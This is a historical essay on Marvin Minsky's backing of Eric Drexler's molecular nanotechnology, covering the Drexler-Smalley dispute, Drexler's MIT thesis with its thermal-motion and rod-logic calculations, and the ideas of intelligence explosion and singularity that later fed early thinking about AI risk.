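# Marvin Minsky, Eric Drexler and the path from nanotechnology to early thinking about AI risk

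## The people and ideas behind the story

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who helped found the field of artificial intelligence. K. Eric Drexler (born 1955) is the American engineer who proposed molecular nanotechnology, the use of molecular machines to build products by placing atoms or molecules precisely. He explained the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Minsky wrote its foreword and later supervised Drexler's doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

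The book is also part of the history of AI risk, the concern that advanced AI could harm or displace humanity. Drexler warned that self-copying machines and thinking machines could each displace humanity, and some of the people who took up AI risk over the next two decades had read him or encountered his ideas secondhand. It is harder to determine how much he influenced them and how much Minsky influenced him.

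### Marvin Minsky up to 1986

Minsky grew up in New York, the son of an eye surgeon, and took degrees in mathematics at Harvard (1950) and Princeton (1954). In 1951 he built SNARC, a learning machine with about four hundred vacuum tubes and forty magnetic clutches. The clutches turned dials, and each dial set how likely one simulated nerve cell was to pass a signal to another. SNARC could imitate a rat learning its way through a maze, but it learned slowly on harder problems, and a larger network sometimes did worse than a small one. Minsky (1996) recalled in the chapter *Smart Machines* that these failures turned him towards tackling problems "from the top down", by asking what methods a problem-solver needs and how it should represent what it knows.

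Minsky joined MIT in 1958, and a year later he and John McCarthy founded its artificial intelligence laboratory. In 1961 he published "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", a long survey that sorted the new field's work into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. The Independent's obituary of him quoted the paper's forecast of an era "strongly influenced, and quite possibly dominated, by intelligent problem-solving machines". He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1969.

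When Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation*, Minsky was finishing his theory of the society of mind, which holds that a mind consists of many simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. He and his colleague Seymour Papert developed it after a disappointing attempt in the 1960s to build a robot with a camera and a hand. One researcher wrote a program to find the edges of objects, but edges were often hidden or faint, or belonged to a pattern painted on the surface. Another tried to pick out surfaces by their texture and shading, which also worked only some of the time. Minsky and Papert concluded that no single method would ever be reliable and that the hard part was getting many methods to work together. Minsky concluded from the theory, against the taste of many scientists, that psychologists should stop looking for a few basic laws of thought, because the brain is a heap of improvised parts,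 many of which evolved to correct the faults of older ones.

Minsky completed his book on the theory, *The Society of Mind*, at about the same time as Drexler completed his. MIT News dates Minsky's book to 1985 in *Marvin Minsky, “father of artificial intelligence,” dies at 88*, while The Independent and the biographical note printed with Minsky's own chapter date it to 1986.

Minsky was also a devoted reader of science fiction and considered its writers the most important original thinkers in the culture. He came to know many of them, and in the 1990s he listed Vernor Vinge, whose idea of a "singularity" appears below, among his friends. This is good evidence that they were friends, but Minsky did not say when the friendship began or what they discussed, so it cannot show that either took an idea from the other.

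### Eric Drexler up to 1981

Drexler worked on space settlement before he turned to nanotechnology. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an association of businessmen, politicians and scientists, published *The Limits to Growth*, a report whose computer simulations suggested that industrial growth would run into the planet's limits. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, responded that people could live in orbiting colonies, built with material launched from the Moon by electromagnetic catapults called "mass drivers". As a student at MIT, Drexler helped O'Neill build a prototype mass driver, and he then sat on the board of the L5 Society, which campaigned for space settlement, according to Distillations' *A Future without Limits*, a review of the historian W. Patrick McCray's book on the two men. Times Higher Education's review, *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, describes both men's programmes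 as attempts to refute *The Limits to Growth*.

Drexler finished his first degree in 1977 and stayed at MIT for a master's in aeronautics and astronautics. In his 1979 thesis, he designed a solar sail, a vast reflective sheet that the pressure of sunlight pushes through space. *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing* (McCray, 2015) describes how Drexler worked out which materials would suit the sail, how to rig panels of them into a structure a few kilometres across, and how to steer it. He also designed a machine, small enough to fit in the space shuttle, that would make the ultra-thin metal film in orbit, and produced small samples of the film in an MIT laboratory.

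A sail that thin was too delicate to fold, launch and unfold, so the film-making machine would have to work in space. The Foresight Institute, which grew up around *Engines of Creation*, traces Drexler's interest in manufacturing to this difficulty. The institute is clearly fond of its own founding story, but the review in *Distillations* also describes the sail films leading him to new ways of making things.

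Drexler also brought a method, which he later named "exploratory engineering". McCray describes it as designing things that nobody can yet build. The designer takes known physics as fixed, ignores the limits of present tools, and asks what a working device could do. Such a study can show that a machine breaks no natural law, but not whether or when anyone will find a practical way to make one.

### The 1981 paper

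Drexler's first scientific publication on the subject appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in September 1981. The byline listed his address as MIT's Space Systems Laboratory, an aerospace lab rather than an AI lab. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz submitted the paper for him.

In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) began with a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that machines could build smaller machines, which could build still smaller ones, down towards the scale of molecules. Drexler proposed starting with molecules instead. Living cells already contain working molecular machinery, most of it protein, and genetic engineers could already make bacteria produce new proteins. Anyone who learned to design proteins could therefore build molecular machines without first building a series of ever smaller ones.

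The obstacle was that chemists could not predict how a protein, a chain of amino acids, folds into its working shape. Drexler replied that predicting how natural proteins fold is harder than designing proteins that fold predictably. Natural selection favors proteins that fold correctly, whether or not their folding is easy to predict, but an engineer can choose to use only the predictable ones. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about $10^{1300}$ possible sequences, so even if only one in $10^{700}$ folded predictably, some $10^{600}$ usable designs would remain.

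Drexler then proposed building molecular machines in two stages. He matched the parts of ordinary machinery with counterparts in biology: collagen for cables, the rotary motor that drives a swimming bacterium for electric motors, and enzymes for clamps and tools. Protein machines built from these parts could hold molecules in position and make them react at a chosen spot. But proteins need water and mild temperatures, so he would use the protein machines to build a second generation from tougher, more densely bonded material that could work in a vacuum or in great heat.

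Drexler acknowledged that he was arguing by analogy from one step to the next, without a mathematical proof or a detailed design. He told critics that they would have to deny one of the steps: that engineers could ever design proteins, that proteins could form complex machines, or that protein machines could build a second generation of tougher machines. Biology supports the second step well but the third much less, since no cell makes anything like those tougher machines. Drexler answered that evolution never produced graphite composites either, because it can only reach what small changes lead to. This answers the objection that such machines must be impossible because nature lacks them, but leaves open whether they are practical. Chemists such as Richard Smalley later rejected the scheme.

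Two passages in the paper matter for what came later. Drexler estimated that molecular computers could pack at least $10^{15}$ active elements into a cubic centimetre. He also remarked in passing, while discussing costs, that automated molecular factories could bring labour costs close to zero, including the labour of making more factory equipment. That remark already contains the idea of machinery that makes more of itself.

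### Assemblers, replicators and nanocomputers

The easiest way to learn Drexler's vocabulary is to look at the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins. The cell copies a gene from its DNA onto a strand of RNA. The ribosome moves along this strand and links amino acids into a chain in the order the strand specifies. The finished chain folds into a working protein. A ribosome is therefore a programmable machine that builds molecules, and every cell contains a great many ribosomes.

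An **assembler** is a proposed molecular machine that would do the same kind of work as a ribosome, with far fewer restrictions. A ribosome can use only amino acids and can add them only to the end of a chain. As Drexler describes it in *Engines of Creation*, an assembler could bond almost any reactive molecule that chemists use to any chosen place on a solid workpiece, so it could build almost any stable structure, in metal, ceramic or diamond. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* gives one of Drexler's examples, a "meat machine" the size of a microwave oven. The owner would shovel in grass clippings and take out fresh beef two hours later. The machine would make beef by putting molecules in the right places, as cattle do using grass, air, water and sunlight.

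A **replicator** is anything that makes copies of itself. In Drexler's writing, it usually means a system of assemblers that can build another like itself. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* gives the example of a potato, which is cheap despite its intricate molecular machinery because it needs only soil, water, air and sunlight to make more potatoes. Thirty doublings turn one potato, or one machine, into more than a billion. An assembler need not be a replicator. A ribosome makes proteins but can't make another ribosome on its own, whereas a whole cell can copy itself. Drexler was lecturing widely on "replicating assemblers" by 1985, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of self-copying machinery. His warning about "gray goo", replicators that escape control and consume the living world, is about self-copying rather than assembly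 in general.

A **nanocomputer** is a computer with parts the size of molecules. *Engines of Creation* illustrates the idea with a machine from Minsky's own laboratory, which Danny Hillis and Brian Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, to play noughts and crosses. It was yards across, full of turning rods, and had no electronics. Drexler calculated that if the rods were only a few atoms wide, a mechanical computer with a billion bytes of memory would fit in a box the size of a bacterium. Mechanical signals travel about 100,000 times more slowly than electrical ones, but they would have only a millionth as far to go, so the delay would be about a tenth of that in the computers of 1986. Electronic nanocomputers would be faster still. The book connects nanotechnology to AI through this small size and high speed, because a machine that computes as much as a brain might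 then fit in very little space.

Drexler expected these developments to spread across the world within ten to fifty years of 1986. Forty years later, nobody has built an assembler of the kind he described. The Foresight Institute acknowledges that he and others later dropped the idea of manufacturing with swarms of microscopic assemblers, which they considered inefficient, and proposed a desktop factory instead.

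### Runaway intelligence and the people who expected it

The idea of an **intelligence explosion** predates Drexler's work on nanotechnology. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. Machines make machines in Good's process, as they do with Drexler's replicator, but each round is meant to produce a more intelligent machine rather than another copy.

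The **singularity** is Vernor Vinge's word for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science in San Diego, used the word in print in 1983, ten years before the essay that made it famous. He meant it partly as a writer's complaint that an author cannot write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself, and that nobody can forecast a world run by such minds.

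The **extropians** were a transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and 1990s that wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Their magazine, *Extropy*, began in 1988, and an email list followed. They favoured rapid technological self-improvement, including longer lives and greater intelligence, and hoped nanotechnology would help achieve it.

A **singularitarian** believes that a singularity is possible and works to bring it about or to make it go well. These aims can conflict, since someone who wants a singularity soon may take less care over how it turns out. The best-known early singularitarian, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was active on the extropians' email list and later co-founded the Singularity Institute.

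### The dates, and the question

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1981 | Drexler publishes *Molecular engineering* in PNAS |
| 1986 | *Engines of Creation* appears, with Minsky's foreword; Drexler and Christine Peterson found the Foresight Institute |
| 1991 | Drexler receives his doctorate from MIT |
| 1992 | Drexler publishes *Nanosystems*, a technical book based on his thesis |
| 1993 | Vinge presents his essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" |
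| 2000 | Yudkowsky and two supporters found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence |

An entry in the table did not necessarily lead to the one after it. Good had described runaway machine intelligence sixteen years before Drexler's first paper on molecular machines, and Vinge had published on the singularity three years before *Engines of Creation*. Someone worried about AI in 2000 could have taken the idea from either of them rather than from Drexler. A resemblance between two texts is therefore weak evidence of influence. A citation, a signed foreword or a thesis record is much stronger evidence, and a memory written down decades later falls somewhere in between. Which ideas passed from Minsky to Drexler, and from Drexler to the first people who worked on AI risk, and what is the evidence?

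## How Minsky backed Drexler at MIT

The clearest evidence of Minsky's support for Drexler is the 1986 foreword and the 1991 doctorate. Drexler had no professorship and his proposal belonged to no established field, so the approval of a famous MIT scientist helped him a good deal. But Minsky was famous for his work in AI, and many who later called the proposal impossible were chemists.

### Before *Engines of Creation*

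Drexler and Minsky had many chances to meet at MIT. Drexler applied there in 1973, hoping to study space colonies, according to Times Higher Education, and he was still there, as a research affiliate, when the book came out. Minsky taught at MIT throughout those years.

The book's acknowledgments, included in the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), are better evidence. Drexler thanked about eighty people for reading and criticising drafts of the book or the papers that led up to it, including Minsky, the physicists Freeman Dyson and Philip Morrison, and the cryonics pioneer Robert Ettinger. He wrote that some had sent brief letters and others detailed revisions, but not who had done which. He reserved his special thanks for two other people, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson. So Minsky commented on at least some of this material before publication, but the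 acknowledgments are no evidence that he shaped the argument.

In his foreword, Minsky wrote that Drexler had for many years put his ideas before both the most conservative sceptics and the most wishful dreamers in scientific communities like the one around MIT, had listened carefully to them, and had sometimes changed his mind. This account suggests that Minsky had known of the work for some time and had seen these discussions himself. Neither man says in the book when or how they first met.

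Minsky had his own reasons to like the idea. In *Virtual Molecular Reality*, Minsky (1995) recalled that he and two college friends had talked about a miniature machine shop that would build another a tenth of its size, and so on down to atoms. He was writing some forty years later, when nanotechnology already had a name, so he may have remembered the idea as neater than it was. More broadly, the historian Patrick McCray (2012) describes the promoters of both nanotechnology and AI as heirs of an older modernist faith in mechanical progress, which would make an AI researcher and a designer of molecular machines natural allies.

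### The argument of the foreword

Minsky began the foreword by calling the book "enormously original" and its thinking "technically sound". He then raised the obvious difficulty that nobody seems able to predict where technology will go. He thought the most successful attempts had come from science fiction writers such as Jules Verne, H. G. Wells and Arthur C. Clarke. Some of them knew a great deal of science, but Minsky credited their success mainly to their interest in the pressures and choices that people in their imagined societies would face.

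Minsky accepted Arthur C. Clarke's rule that nobody can predict the details of technology more than about fifty years ahead, and gave two reasons for it. First, nobody can tell that far in advance which technologies will prove feasible, because anyone who could see that clearly could probably build them much sooner, given the will. Second, society will change in the meantime in ways that are just as hard to guess. He compared a long-range forecast to a tall, slender tower in which every storey rests on the one below, and thought people were right not to trust it.

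Minsky proposed three ways to build a sounder tower, and credited Drexler with all of them:

- Start from very firm foundations. Drexler, he wrote, had built on the soundest parts of present technical knowledge.
- Support each important step in several different ways before taking the next, because no single reason can withstand so many unknowns.
- Distrust your own judgement, since wishes and fears bias everyone's thinking unnoticed, and expose the ideas to critics.

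The second rule is harder to satisfy than it looks. Several supports strengthen an argument only if they do not share a weakness. Drexler later argued that several separate routes led to assemblers, and Reason describes three of them: designing proteins that fold into machine parts, moving atoms with fine probes, and designing molecules that fit themselves together. If one route fails, another may succeed. But all three lead to the same kind of machine, so having three routes does not help if a general-purpose assembler turns out to be impractical for some reason of chemistry.

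Some of Minsky's praise also deserves more weight than the rest. He was a useful witness on the third rule because he had apparently seen Drexler argue with sceptics. On the first rule, he was vouching for the book's chemistry and molecular physics, where he had less authority as a mathematician and computer scientist.

In the foreword, Minsky then follows the book's reasoning that what people can do depends on what they can build. If they could stack atoms, they could make machines smaller than living cells and materials lighter and stronger than any available. These would lead to better spacecraft, and to tiny devices that travel through the capillaries to repair cells, heal disease and reverse ageing.

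Minsky came to his own subject, machine intelligence, only after all this. He wrote that people could also assemble these tiny parts into intelligent machines, perhaps from trillions of tiny processors working in parallel. The processors would make descriptions, compare them with recorded patterns, and draw on memories of earlier experiments. This resembles his own theory of the society of mind. He offered it as a possibility and didn't try to explain how the processors would cooperate, which had been the hard part in his own work on robots.

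Minsky then returned to the fifty-year limit, saying he thought that once people could stack atoms, fifty years might bring more change than everything since near-medieval times. He thought the previous half-century had been much less dramatic than people liked to believe. In his view, television had changed the world less than radio, and radio less than the telephone. Aeroplanes had cut journeys from days to hours, but railways and cars had already cut them from weeks to days.

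Minsky compared nanotechnology to the replacement of sticks and stones by metals and cements, and to the harnessing of electricity. He thought only the inventions of language and writing were comparable to AI in their effect on how people think and how they might come to think about themselves.

In his foreword, Minsky did not mention replicators that escape control, or intelligent machines that turn against people or displace them, although the book has a chapter called "Engines of Destruction". He wrote that the new alternatives bore on wealth or poverty, health or sickness, and peace or war, and he praised Drexler for suggesting how to evaluate them. He closed with what humanity "might become, should we persist in making new technologies". Forewords are short and meant to recommend a book, so the omission is poor evidence that he saw no danger, but it does mean that the foreword can't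 be cited as an early warning about AI.

### Minsky's name as a credential

Reviewers noticed the foreword at once but used it in different ways. Two weeks before the book came out, Kirkus Reviews (1986) said that readers might presume from a foreword by an authority on AI that the book was about computers getting smaller, and that they would be right. This is an odd description of a book about building with molecules. The review ended by recommending the book to people who followed "current computer controversies".

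The Kirkus reviewer did not treat Minsky's approval as proof, and found plenty of science fiction and "cockeyed optimism" in the book, along with some blurry thinking and misquotation. The reviewer predicted that some critics would call the whole business preposterous, and concluded that some of it no doubt was preposterous but some might not be.

In his *Editor's Notes* (1987) for Compute!, a magazine for home-computer users, editorial director Richard Mansfield assured readers that Drexler was no "mystic on the fringes of modern science", despite the astonishing claims in his book, because noted scientists backed his ideas. Minsky was the only one he named. Mansfield's readers knew Minsky from AI, and many of them couldn't check the chemistry, so they had to rely on his reputation, though a chemist's assessment would have been better evidence.

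Another prominent AI researcher, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1986), also took an early interest in Drexler's book and reviewed it for *Technology Review* that October. A book on molecular engineering had reached the AI world within months. Minsky's foreword may well have helped, though Moravec could have found the book another way.

### The doctorate

Drexler went back to MIT for a doctorate. By the usual account, the department of electrical engineering and computer science refused to approve his plan of study. He then moved to the Media Lab, whose academic programme belonged to MIT's School of Architecture and Planning.

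MIT's records support only the end of this story. The university's catalogue entry for the thesis, Drexler (1991), *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, lists the Department of Architecture and names Marvin L. Minsky as the adviser. That fits a move to the Media Lab, where Minsky worked by the time he published his talk on nanotechnology. But the entry cannot confirm that another department refused Drexler, or explain why. That department may have thought the science unsound, or that a thesis about molecular machines belonged somewhere else.

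The author's note in Drexler's anniversary edition later described his degree as a PhD in Molecular Nanotechnology, the first of its kind. That describes the subject fairly, but MIT's catalogue still lists the thesis under architecture.

In the summer of 1990, Drexler was a visiting scholar in computer science at Stanford, as the reporter Simson Garfinkel noted in a critique for *Whole Earth Review*. Garfinkel had studied chemistry at MIT and had come across a student group there that discussed nanotechnology. He was struck that its members were computer scientists rather than chemists.

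For *Critique of Nanotechnology*, Garfinkel interviewed several MIT chemists, including Rick Danheiser, who later played a part in Drexler's doctorate. Danheiser told Garfinkel that some of Drexler's proposed structures "can't possibly exist". He also thought the enthusiasts were doing chemistry a service by making it glamorous to schoolchildren, and he was reluctant to discourage them.

Two years later, Danheiser was much warmer. In a 2004 article for *Wired*, Ed Regis reported that in 1992 Danheiser called the work "very impressive" and added, "I couldn't have done a better job." Finney (2004) posted long extracts from the article to the extropians' email list in *Wired article on Drexler*. Regis described Danheiser as Drexler's thesis adviser, but MIT's catalogue lists only Minsky in that role, so Danheiser was more probably a member of the committee that examined the thesis.

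Julius Rebek, another chemist in the department, disagreed. He told Regis that the thesis "showed utter contempt for chemistry". He said its passages on mechanosynthesis, the building of molecules by mechanically pushing reactive parts together, might as well have come from "somebody on controlled substances". Danheiser and Rebek had the same expertise and were judging the same work, so the degree shows that Drexler satisfied his examiners, but not that MIT's chemists accepted his proposal.

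Minsky was modest about his own part. He told a nanotechnology audience that the great thing about being an MIT professor was having the best teachers, who were called students. He had signed Drexler's thesis, he joked, but if he had tried to write one himself, Drexler would not have signed it. The joke is consistent with the rest of the record, in which Drexler worked out the molecular machinery and Minsky lent support and standing. Minsky added that both men had had trouble with the academic establishment over nanotechnology, so he thought of himself as Drexler's ally in that dispute as well as his supervisor.

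Drexler called Minsky his mentor. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes a November 1998 speech in which Drexler said that his mentor at MIT "advocated rudeness as a means of promoting scientific progress". Drexler then attacked his critics.

### What the thesis shows, and what it only designs

Drexler's thesis runs to nearly five hundred pages, and he turned it into the book *Nanosystems* (1992). Both are works of exploratory engineering, and Drexler built none of the machines they describe.

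Some of Drexler's results are better supported than others. Some are conditional calculations that follow from well-tested physics, such as how far heat will shake a part from its place if the part has a given stiffness. Others are designs for bearings, gears, computers and manufacturing systems, for which Drexler estimated speed, error rates and energy use. These designs lack a complete chemical recipe for making the parts and putting them together, starting from what a laboratory can do today.

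The calculation of thermal motion answers one of the most common objections. Critics asked how anyone could build a machine from molecules, which never stand still. The MIT chemist Robert Silbey made a version of this objection to Garfinkel, complaining that Drexler treated molecules as rigid when in fact they vibrate and bend.

Imagine a molecular part on a spring that pulls it back whenever it strays. The stiffness of the spring, $k_s$, is the force needed to push the part a given distance. At 10 newtons per metre, a force of one billionth of a newton moves it by 0.1 nanometres (nm). Heat gives the part an average energy of $\tfrac{1}{2}k_BT$ for motion in any one direction, where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, the factor that converts temperature into energy. Setting this equal to the average energy stored in the spring gives the typical displacement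 $x$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}k_s\langle x^2\rangle=\tfrac{1}{2}k_BT \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_{\text{rms}}=\sqrt{\frac{k_BT}{k_s}}$$

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, and with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this gives:

$$x_{\text{rms}}=\sqrt{\frac{1.38\times10^{-23}\times 300}{10}}\approx 2\times10^{-11}\ \text{m}=0.02\ \text{nm}$$

An atom is roughly 0.3 nm across, so the part moves by about seven percent of an atom's width. The nanotechnologist Robert Freitas reached a similar figure, about five percent, in a passage Drexler included in the notes to his anniversary edition. Freitas added that even in most liquids at boiling point, a molecule can move only about 0.07 nm from its average position.

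The answer depends heavily on the stiffness. Suppose a reaction goes wrong whenever the part is more than 0.1 nm out of place. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this happens less than one millionth of the time. At 1 newton per metre, the typical displacement rises to 0.064 nm and the reaction goes wrong about one eighth of the time, which would ruin a machine that has to perform billions of operations. Drexler's designs therefore use stiff, densely bonded materials such as diamond. Proteins are floppy by comparison, but a cell can work with them because its molecules can keep colliding until they happen to fit.

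Molecules do vibrate, as Silbey said, so the machines' parts must be stiff, but vibration alone does not rule the machines out. Other physicists and engineers had objected that quantum uncertainty would blur the positions of the atoms. Minsky defended the thesis on this point too, arguing that heat usually matters more than quantum effects at ordinary temperatures.

The calculation does not settle the chemistry. A designer can use it to work out that a tool will hold a reactive molecule within 0.02 nm of the right place, but not whether the molecule will then form the intended bond, form a different one, or stay attached to the tool.

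### Rod logic, and why the title mentions computation

"Applications to computation" in the thesis title refers mainly to rod logic, Drexler's design for a mechanical computer with molecular parts. The Tinkertoy computer from Minsky's laboratory worked on the same general principle, using wooden rods.

In rod logic, thin rods with small knobs slide in channels, and each rod represents 1 when it is forward and 0 when it is back. In one arrangement, an output rod crosses two input rods, each of which puts a knob in the output rod's way when it slides forward. A spring then pulls on the output rod, which can move forward only if neither knob is blocking it. The output is therefore 1 only when both inputs are 0. Engineers call this a NOR gate, and enough NOR gates can form any digital circuit.

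The thermal calculation also matters here because a knob blocks a rod reliably only if both stay in place while the spring is pulling. If the parts were floppy, heat would sometimes let a rod slip past the knob, causing a computing error.

Drexler chose rod logic because its behaviour is easier to calculate, even though electronic nanocomputers would be faster. Electrons in very small circuits can tunnel through barriers that should stop them, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. Strongly bonded atoms mostly stay where they are, so an engineer can work out what a rod will do from its size, stiffness and temperature. Rod logic therefore gives a cautious lower estimate of what molecular computers could achieve. Minsky liked it for much the same reason, and thought that even a child could understand it.

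The scheme also needed computers. An assembler has to read its instructions and steer its arm, so the one in *Engines of Creation* carries a tiny computer. All this made a computer scientist a more suitable adviser than the word "manufacturing" might suggest, but it also explains why chemists were uneasy that Minsky was the adviser. The structures that Danheiser said could not exist were in Drexler's drawings for rod logic. Danheiser called them "anti-aromatic", a chemist's term for ring-shaped molecules whose electron arrangement makes them unusually unstable. He was criticising particular drawings from before the thesis, and a designer can replace a bad structure. Danheiser himself thought it unfortunate that people would see such a drawing and dismiss the whole idea.

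### Whether anyone could build it

Garfinkel raised three of the early objections. He argued that a single loose atom is so reactive that it would stick to an assembler's arm, and that removing it might take more energy than the machine had. He also asked how the machine would see what it was picking up, since the wavelength of visible light is fifty to a hundred times the size of a molecule. Finally, he pointed out that cells rely on diffusion, the random motion that brings molecules together, which Drexler wanted to do without.

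The objection about sight is the weakest of these. A factory robot can work blind if every part arrives in a known position, and Drexler intended his machines to work the same way. The objection about sticking is much more serious, because it concerns what atoms do when they touch.

Drexler replied in the same issue that chemists and physicists were the best people to criticise his proposals, but that as scientists they concentrated on what they could study now, whereas engineers asked what people could build in the future. James Nowick, then finishing a doctorate in chemistry at MIT, saw the same difference but drew the opposite conclusion. He told Garfinkel that nobody in his field could simply publish a prediction of how something would work: "You really have to have scientific results."

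In June 1992 Drexler made his case for nanotechnology to a United States Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. When Gore asked about timing, Drexler answered that fifteen years, or about 2007, "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications, according to Reason. Supporters could point to a 1989 experiment in which IBM researchers dragged 35 xenon atoms across a surface to spell the company's name. This showed that people could place single atoms where they wanted them, but the atoms rested on a very cold surface and formed no strong bonds with one another, so the experiment was still a long way from building a machine part.

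Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, began as an admirer of Drexler. In the early 1990s he gave copies of Drexler's books to Rice's governors. He told Regis that he had read *Engines of Creation* in a single sitting and then read it again. His doubts grew as he thought about the tip of the assembler's arm, where the chemistry would have to happen. He arranged a meeting with Drexler at Stanford and tried to discuss the tip, but felt that Drexler "stonewalled", as if the problem could be left for later. Drexler remembered being frustrated that Smalley kept asking for "irrelevant and impossible control of the motion of every atom".

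Drexler and Smalley took their argument to the public in September 2001, when *Scientific American* published an article by each of them. In *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2001) predicted that the tiniest robots would transform manufacturing and society. Smalley's article ran under a heading about how soon readers would see such robots: "The simple answer is never."

Smalley had two main arguments, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". The first was that a chemical reaction involves many atoms close together, so a machine that controlled the reaction completely would need many fingers in a very small space. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for them all. The second was that atoms would cling to the finger that carried them. Garfinkel had made much the same point in 1990.

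Drexler answered in open letters, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the whole exchange in December 2003. He said he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes have none, yet they carry out precise reactions by holding reactive molecules in the right position. The remaining atoms need no separate control, because their bonds hold them in place. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can make only a limited range of things, and that water would be no use for building in metal or crystal. Outside that setting, he wrote, nobody could get precise enough chemistry by "mushing two molecular objects together". Drexler objected that position matters a great deal in chemistry and that his reactions would need no water.

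By the end Smalley was angry instead about the stories of self-copying machines that devour the world. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. Whether the machines were possible is a separate question from whether it was responsible to frighten people with them, and mixing the two did not help the technical argument.

Drexler was right on one technical point. Smalley refuted the idea of building with molecular "fingers", but Drexler's design did not use them, and living cells prove that precise molecular construction does not need them. However, enzymes do not prove that such construction would work with diamond in a vacuum, and Drexler could not produce a detailed set of reactions that would build a complete machine.

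The disagreement was partly about who had to prove what. Drexler told Regis that the question was not whether some things wouldn't work, but "Are there enough things that will?" He was claiming that some workable set of reactions exists, which supporters could establish only by finding such a set and critics could not disprove by ruling out one reaction after another. Finney, who was sympathetic to Drexler and wrote for mostly sympathetic readers, thought that the burden of proof lay with Drexler and that on those terms Drexler lost. Some of Finney's fellow extropians argued that so powerful a technology deserved investigation if there was any chance that Drexler was right. That is a good argument for funding research, but it is not evidence that the machines would work.

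Some critics were also attacking a design that Drexler had already changed. *Nanosystems* replaced microscopic assemblers with desktop factories, which would use mills instead of swarms of robot arms. In these mills, wheels would pass atoms or small molecules to workpieces moving on a belt. Yet in 1999 Ralph Merkle, a director of Drexler's Foresight Institute, still told MIT Technology Review that self-replicating assemblers with robotic arms were the most likely route, so the older design still had support among Drexler's allies when critics attacked it.

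Drexler lost influence because of the quarrel. He was not among the guests when President George W. Bush signed a law to fund nanotechnology research in 2003, as McCray (2013) recounts in *The Once & Future Nano King*. The research that the law supported had little to do with molecular manufacturing. In 2006, the physicist Richard Jones remarked that Drexler's was "the name that can't be spoken in polite society".

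That same year a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the national nanotechnology programme at the request of Congress. The committee questioned experts on molecular manufacturing and examined the analysis in *Nanosystems*. According to Drexler, it found that quantities such as error rates, speed and efficiency "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". It recommended funding experiments that would link the abstract models to real demonstrations.

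Drexler called this an informed judgement at last, after twenty years. Even in his own summary, which he had every reason to make favourable, it is not an endorsement. The committee did not find the fatal error that Smalley had claimed to see, but it also declined to say that the machines would work as calculated, and it asked for the experimental evidence that chemists had wanted since 1990. A little such evidence already existed. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues had reported using the tip of an atomic force microscope to manipulate selected single atoms by mechanical contact. This demonstrated mechanical control over strongly bound atoms, though it is very far from a factory.

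By 2013 Drexler was a visitor at Oxford. In his book *Radical Abundance* he replaced "nanotechnology" with "atomically precise manufacturing", because the older word had come to cover everything from sunscreen particles to government programmes. McCray saw this as an attempt at rehabilitation, and thought the core of the proposal was still to build things atom by atom, as it had been in the 1980s.

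The first step of Drexler's 1981 argument was that engineers would learn to design proteins, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing so. The last step was to use protein machines to build a second generation of tougher machines, which nobody has done.

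## What the book says about thinking machines

In chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation*, "Thinking Machines", Drexler argued that computers would take over from human chemists more and more of the work of designing this machinery, and that the resulting machinery would make computers far faster. The chapter is the closest to Minsky's own field, so it is the obvious place to look for his influence.

### How mindless matter produced minds

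Drexler began with evolution. RNA molecules that copy themselves in a test tube have no nerves, yet selection favours the ones whose behaviour gets them copied. Some bacteria swim straight while conditions improve and tumble in a random direction when conditions worsen. A flatworm can learn by trial and error which way to turn in a simple maze. Psychologists call an animal's tendency to repeat behaviour that brings good results the Law of Effect.

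Trial and error in the real world is slow and sometimes fatal. Drexler took the next step from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose essay "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" he cites. An animal with a model of the world in its brain can try an action on the model first, and drop it if the imagined result is bad. It can also revise the model and keep the versions that guide it better. People can also pass their models on through language and revise the standards they use to judge them. At every level, variants arise and something else selects among them.

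If minds arose in this way, they need no special mind-substance, and nothing in principle stops a machine from having a mind. In a later note Drexler added that nothing suggests the mind relies on quantum mechanics in any special way. He also quoted the software engineer Mark S. Miller, who wondered why people could make intelligence in the bedroom "but not in the laboratory". The book's glossary, which a student group at MIT compiled, calls the opposite view "biochauvinism", the prejudice that living things will always have a monopoly on intelligence and self-reproduction.

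The argument works like Drexler's use of the ribosome as evidence for assemblers. Both reason that if nature has already done something, the laws of physics allow it. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines can never think, but it doesn't show how to build a thinking machine or when one might arrive.

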